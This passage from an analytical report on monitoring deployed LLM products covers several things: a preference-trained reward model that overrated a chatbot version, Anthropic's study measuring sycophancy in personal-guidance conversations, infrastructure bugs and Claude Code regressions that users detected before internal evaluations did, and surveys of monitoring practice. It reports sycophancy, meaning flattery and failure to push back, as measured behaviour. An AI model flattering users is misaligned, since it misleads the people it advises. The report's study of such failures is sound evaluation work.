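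Meta's team now uses these predictors only to help rank candidate answers for training. The team also had a failure with a different reward, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. On samples of user traffic, that model rated version 12 of the chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. In the A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The test revealed the problem because it measured engagement, which was separate from the reward. Engagement wouldn't suit a support company, though, because longer support conversations shouldn't count as a success.

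### A published measure of sycophancy

A company can measure sycophancy without relying on users to object to it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and a classifier picked out roughly 38,000 of those in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each one on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise proportionate and spoke frankly.

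It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

To check the grader, Anthropic's researchers revised its prompts and manually verified a small subset of its verdicts, using only conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which are not a random sample. The post reports no error rates from this check, though they could change the estimate substantially. If the grader had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the true rate would be about 8%. With the same sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would be under 5%. The differences between topics are large enough to help decide where to look first, although a grader that misclassifies respectful religious language as flattery would inflate the rate for spirituality.

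Anthropic used the findings to write training scenarios about relationships, and another copy of Claude graded the answers. It then gave newer models the openings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Anthropic notes that many other things changed between the models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed may also have made those models look worse. Because Claude models graded both the training answers and the results, human labels on the new model's answers would be stronger evidence.

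### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

User feedback misled OpenAI before its launch, but at Anthropic it revealed faults that other checks had missed. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic was relying on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but none of its evaluations captured the problem users were describing.

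The first bug began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Users started to complain early that month, but their reports looked like normal variation. Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August, when there were enough reports to prompt one. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers made the bug much worse, and complaints jumped. Engineers didn't immediately connect the complaints to the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

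The share of users affected was larger than the share of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that also offer Claude.

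A fault that affects so little traffic is easy to miss in an average. Suppose 0.8% of the support company's conversations went to a faulty server and half of those failed. The judge's apparent failure rate would rise from 3.87% to 4.21%. That rise is within the 0.6-point limit that allows for normal daily variation. A separate chart for the faulty server would show an apparent failure rate of 46.5%. The company can draw that chart only if it records which server and which version produced each reply.

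Two other things hid the bugs. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a coding test that checks only the finished program will pass even if the model made and corrected an error along the way. The user still sees the error and waits for the correction. The privacy controls mentioned earlier also kept engineers from examining many of the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic responded with tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters, because the second bug had occasionally put Thai or Chinese text into English answers.

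### The Claude Code complaints

Six months later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints in March and April 2026 to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, so the metrics had detected the loss, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. Users later said they would rather have the more intelligent setting, although most had kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. A company could easily have mistaken their keeping the default for approval.

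The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and employees' own use of the product. An unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug probably also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the program could no longer reuse stored work. Counting how often that reuse failed might have exposed the bug without anyone having to judge an answer.

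The third change was an instruction to Claude to keep its replies short. Weeks of testing had found no decline. Anthropic later tested the instruction with a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Days | Published share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% |
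| Corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | None |
| Error in choosing words (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 | None |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | None |
| Reasoning deleted every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | None |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | None |

*The fix for the first bug did not reach every platform until later.*

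The Claude Code changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic says the people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find the causes. It now plans to have more staff use the public version, test every change to the system prompt on a broad set of evaluations, and release changes gradually if they might make Claude less capable.

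A wave of complaints doesn't always have such clear causes. In October 2025, OpenAI's team for Codex, its coding assistant, looked into similar reports. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) describes several smaller issues and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

### Why these incidents can't measure how well monitoring works

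Incident reports mostly cover faults that the metrics missed, so they can't show a metric's sensitivity. If OpenAI's A/B tests stopped ten bad updates before April 2025, those updates never became public incidents. The reports also can't show how many false alarms the same tests raised.

Users revealed the fault in all three cases, but that doesn't mean they find most faults. Companies are more likely to publish an explanation when customers have already complained in public. A fault that users liked or never noticed could have gone unreported. The support company has far fewer customers than ChatGPT or Claude, so it may not get enough complaints to reveal a fault that affects 0.8% of its customers.

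Companies also choose what to include in their incident reports. OpenAI's accounts omit the rise in daily returns and the fact that the restored version was also sycophantic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* reports that users raised the issue of Claude Code passing some tasks to a cheaper model, which Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention. It also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, in which she found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first. The symptoms she reported fit Anthropic's three causes, but the explanation doesn't confirm all her claims.

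Finally, these incidents can't show whether the improved monitoring helped, because nobody ran the same product with and without it. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, but the following spring its evaluations still failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The new faults were in the Claude Code product, not in the systems that run the model, and Anthropic says it could immediately confirm those systems were unaffected. The earlier improvements may have made that confirmation possible.

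## Surveys of monitoring practice

Detailed incident reports come from a few large companies. Literature reviews, interviews and questionnaires cover many more teams, so they can show which metrics are common and where teams have trouble. They can't show that a common metric works, because they record what people say they do without comparing the metrics with labels.

### What the monitoring literature covers

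The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers conventional machine-learning systems as well as LLMs. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, and found 6,860 distinct items. They kept 60 after screening and added 34 by following citations to and from those 60.

Of the 94 sources, 37 are conference or journal papers. The other 57 consist of 39 websites for monitoring tools, 16 preprints, a technical report and a blog post.

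The review left out methods that nobody had used outside a benchmark or simulation, which would exclude many of the uncertainty scores and drift detectors described earlier. It also left out non-academic sources whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors. It did not rate the quality of the sources it kept, and it counted each one once, however many teams use the tool. The counts therefore describe what people publish and sell, not how often operators use each method.

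The sources most often describe monitoring operational performance (such as speed, errors and cost), input drift, safety, and prediction drift. The main methods for detecting problems are fixed thresholds, distances between distributions, hand-written rules and LLM judges. None of the sources covers a whole system, from incoming data to business results.

Of the 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and most of those report no test of whether it works:

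| Evaluation reported | Conference and journal papers | Websites, preprints and other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| In live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Some vendors report adoption figures. Coralogix says more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise says it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs. Wide use suggests that people find a tool useful, but it doesn't measure the tool's sensitivity or how many false alarms it raises.

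The evaluations that do exist mostly measure predictive accuracy, data drift and speed. Few measure whether monitoring helped staff or improved business results.

The evidence is weakest for generative AI, which includes the LLM systems this report covers. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, 46 are from outside conferences and journals, and 33 are tool websites.

### Heavy reliance on drift

Many sources describe monitoring drift in inputs or predictions, but only two describe monitoring concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes. The outdated refund policy is an example, because customers still ask the same question but the correct answer has changed.

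Concept drift rarely appears in these sources, probably because detecting it usually requires up-to-date labels. Fifteen sources report missing or late labels as a problem. Eight offer some help through other proxies, but Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of those proxies as an open problem.

Fifteen sources report poor alerts or badly set thresholds, and 19 offer partial remedies, such as thresholds that adapt to the data. Practitioners still complain about false and badly prioritised alerts.

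The most common complaint, reported in 31 sources, is that teams can't tell which part of the system caused a problem. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do most of the investigating.

### How teams choose metrics

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews conducted between February and May 2025 with 19 people who work on LLM products. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and industry conferences. The participants worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, and most built on other companies' models.

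Seventeen participants described collecting user feedback, 15 consulted subject experts, and 12 started with "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged the answers by feel. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but only three used LLM judges. Participants in open-ended interviews can forget to mention a practice, so these counts are best read as minimums.

Participants often chose metrics that were easy to explain or act on:

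- One data scientist used only measures that he could do something to improve.
- Another chose F1 because it gave colleagues a single number, even if they didn't know what F1 was.
- A team that makes case-management software chose "groundedness", which measures whether the customer's documents support an answer, because colleagues objected to it least.

These are sensible reasons for choosing a metric that people will use, but they don't make the metric valid. Groundedness, for example, measures whether a response is supported by its source, so it can't detect that a policy in the source is outdated.

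Larger surveys also find informal methods. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) combined 26 interviews at Microsoft with 332 survey responses. In van der Maden and colleagues' summary, 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Those figures describe one company when it was beginning to build LLM products, so they may no longer hold even there.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are LLM systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. They interviewed 20 teams, starting with their own professional contacts, and received 306 responses to an online survey. The main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of these deployed agents, 74% were evaluated mainly by people, with LLM judges and other methods as additional checks. Three-quarters of teams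 used A/B tests or expert feedback instead of formal benchmarks.

The 95% margin of error on the 74% would be about nine percentage points if the 86 responses were a random sample. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues advertised the survey at a summit and a meetup on AI agents, in an online course and through professional networks. People who attend such events may evaluate their systems more carefully than others do, or may be more willing to answer questions about evaluation. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

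Human evaluation is also more practical for many of these agents than for the support assistant. About half served a company's own employees, and 43% had only hundreds of users. In the interviews, even agents for outside customers typically assisted an expert who checked the output. The support assistant answers customers directly and has far too many conversations for people to read. The 74% also does not measure how often teams review a sample of live traffic by hand, because a team can rely mainly on human evaluation and still read very little of that traffic.

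### What teams do about a bad score

Even an accurate metric may not lead to any change. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One participant, whose team measured groundedness, asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" The best answer she got was that the team would watch for trends. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the score were bad enough, nobody answered.

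An overall score often doesn't show whether a fault is in the prompt, the model, the document search or the way these parts work together. One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to improve without knowing its cause.

Another participant avoided this problem by first listing the outcomes that the product must prevent, then turning each into a requirement and writing tests for it. A failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. For the support company, a failed test for "states the current refund deadline" would be much easier to act on than a fall in average quality.

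It is often unclear who should set the threshold. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, people mostly choose the metrics themselves, while software often helps set baselines and thresholds. Thirty of the 94 sources report organisational problems such as missing skills or unclear responsibility. An alert can therefore go off when nobody is responsible for investigating it or authorised to withdraw a release.

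Interviews and surveys also give a limited view of how teams make these decisions. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, notes that most such research relies on aggregated data or after-the-fact accounts. Watching a team at work can show what it does when a score falls, which may differ from what members later remember or choose to report.

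### Criteria that change as reviewers read

The human labels used to check a metric can shift because reviewers change their minds about what counts as a failure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Developers in the study revised their criteria rapidly as they graded outputs, because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), which describes a tool for writing judge criteria, also reports that users need to see outputs before they can define the criteria.

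Suppose the support company's staff label 500 random conversations. Halfway through, they notice replies that give the right refund deadline but don't mention that the shoes must be unworn, and they start failing those too. If the true failure rate is 1% under the old criteria and 2% under the new ones, the mixed sample would give about 1.5%, which is wrong under both.

The new criteria also change the judge's error rates, even if the judge stays the same. It still flags 90% of the original failures, but if its prompt doesn't mention missing conditions, it might flag only 3% of the new ones. Its overall sensitivity would then be about 47%. Regrading the anchor set against its old labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge would give the same verdicts as before. Staff would have to relabel the earlier conversations and the anchors under the new criteria, then update the judge's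 prompt.

Criteria drift can start again whenever the company changes its model or prompt, because new outputs may have faults nobody has seen before. *Who Validates the Validators?* notes that users may then have to rethink their criteria or regrade outputs.

Revised criteria aren't always better, though. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether reviewers are changing their standards or only reacting to the particular outputs they see. It recommends that experts write detailed criteria before seeing any outputs, then review a selection of outputs for anything they missed. The support company could also test a revised rule on new conversations. If reviewers who didn't write the rule agree with the results, the rule is probably more than a reaction to a few odd replies.

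### Official guidance

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to document unsolved problems, and it sets no metrics, thresholds or sampling rates. Their three workshops took place in April and May 2025. Two were by invitation, one for 33 federal staff and one for 26 outside experts. The third had 157 attendees, including model developers, deployers and academic researchers.

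The report divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its wider effects on society. An operator could use these categories to look for gaps in a dashboard. For example, the support company's judge and drift measures would fall mostly into the first category.

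The report's material on thresholds is mostly questions. Attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and said that operators need "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review or correction. They also asked how often to monitor, who should do it, and whether "continuous" monitoring is really continuous. One attendee said it was unclear what anyone planned to do when a monitor detected an anomaly. The team with no plan for a low groundedness score had a similar problem.

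The quotations come from notes because the organisers did not record the workshops. The report includes no count of how many attendees raised each point, so it can't show how widespread any of these problems are.

Some operators have a legal duty to monitor even though the methods are unsettled. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after a product reaches the market, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Neither the Act nor the American report specifies a failure rate at which a company should withdraw a support assistant.
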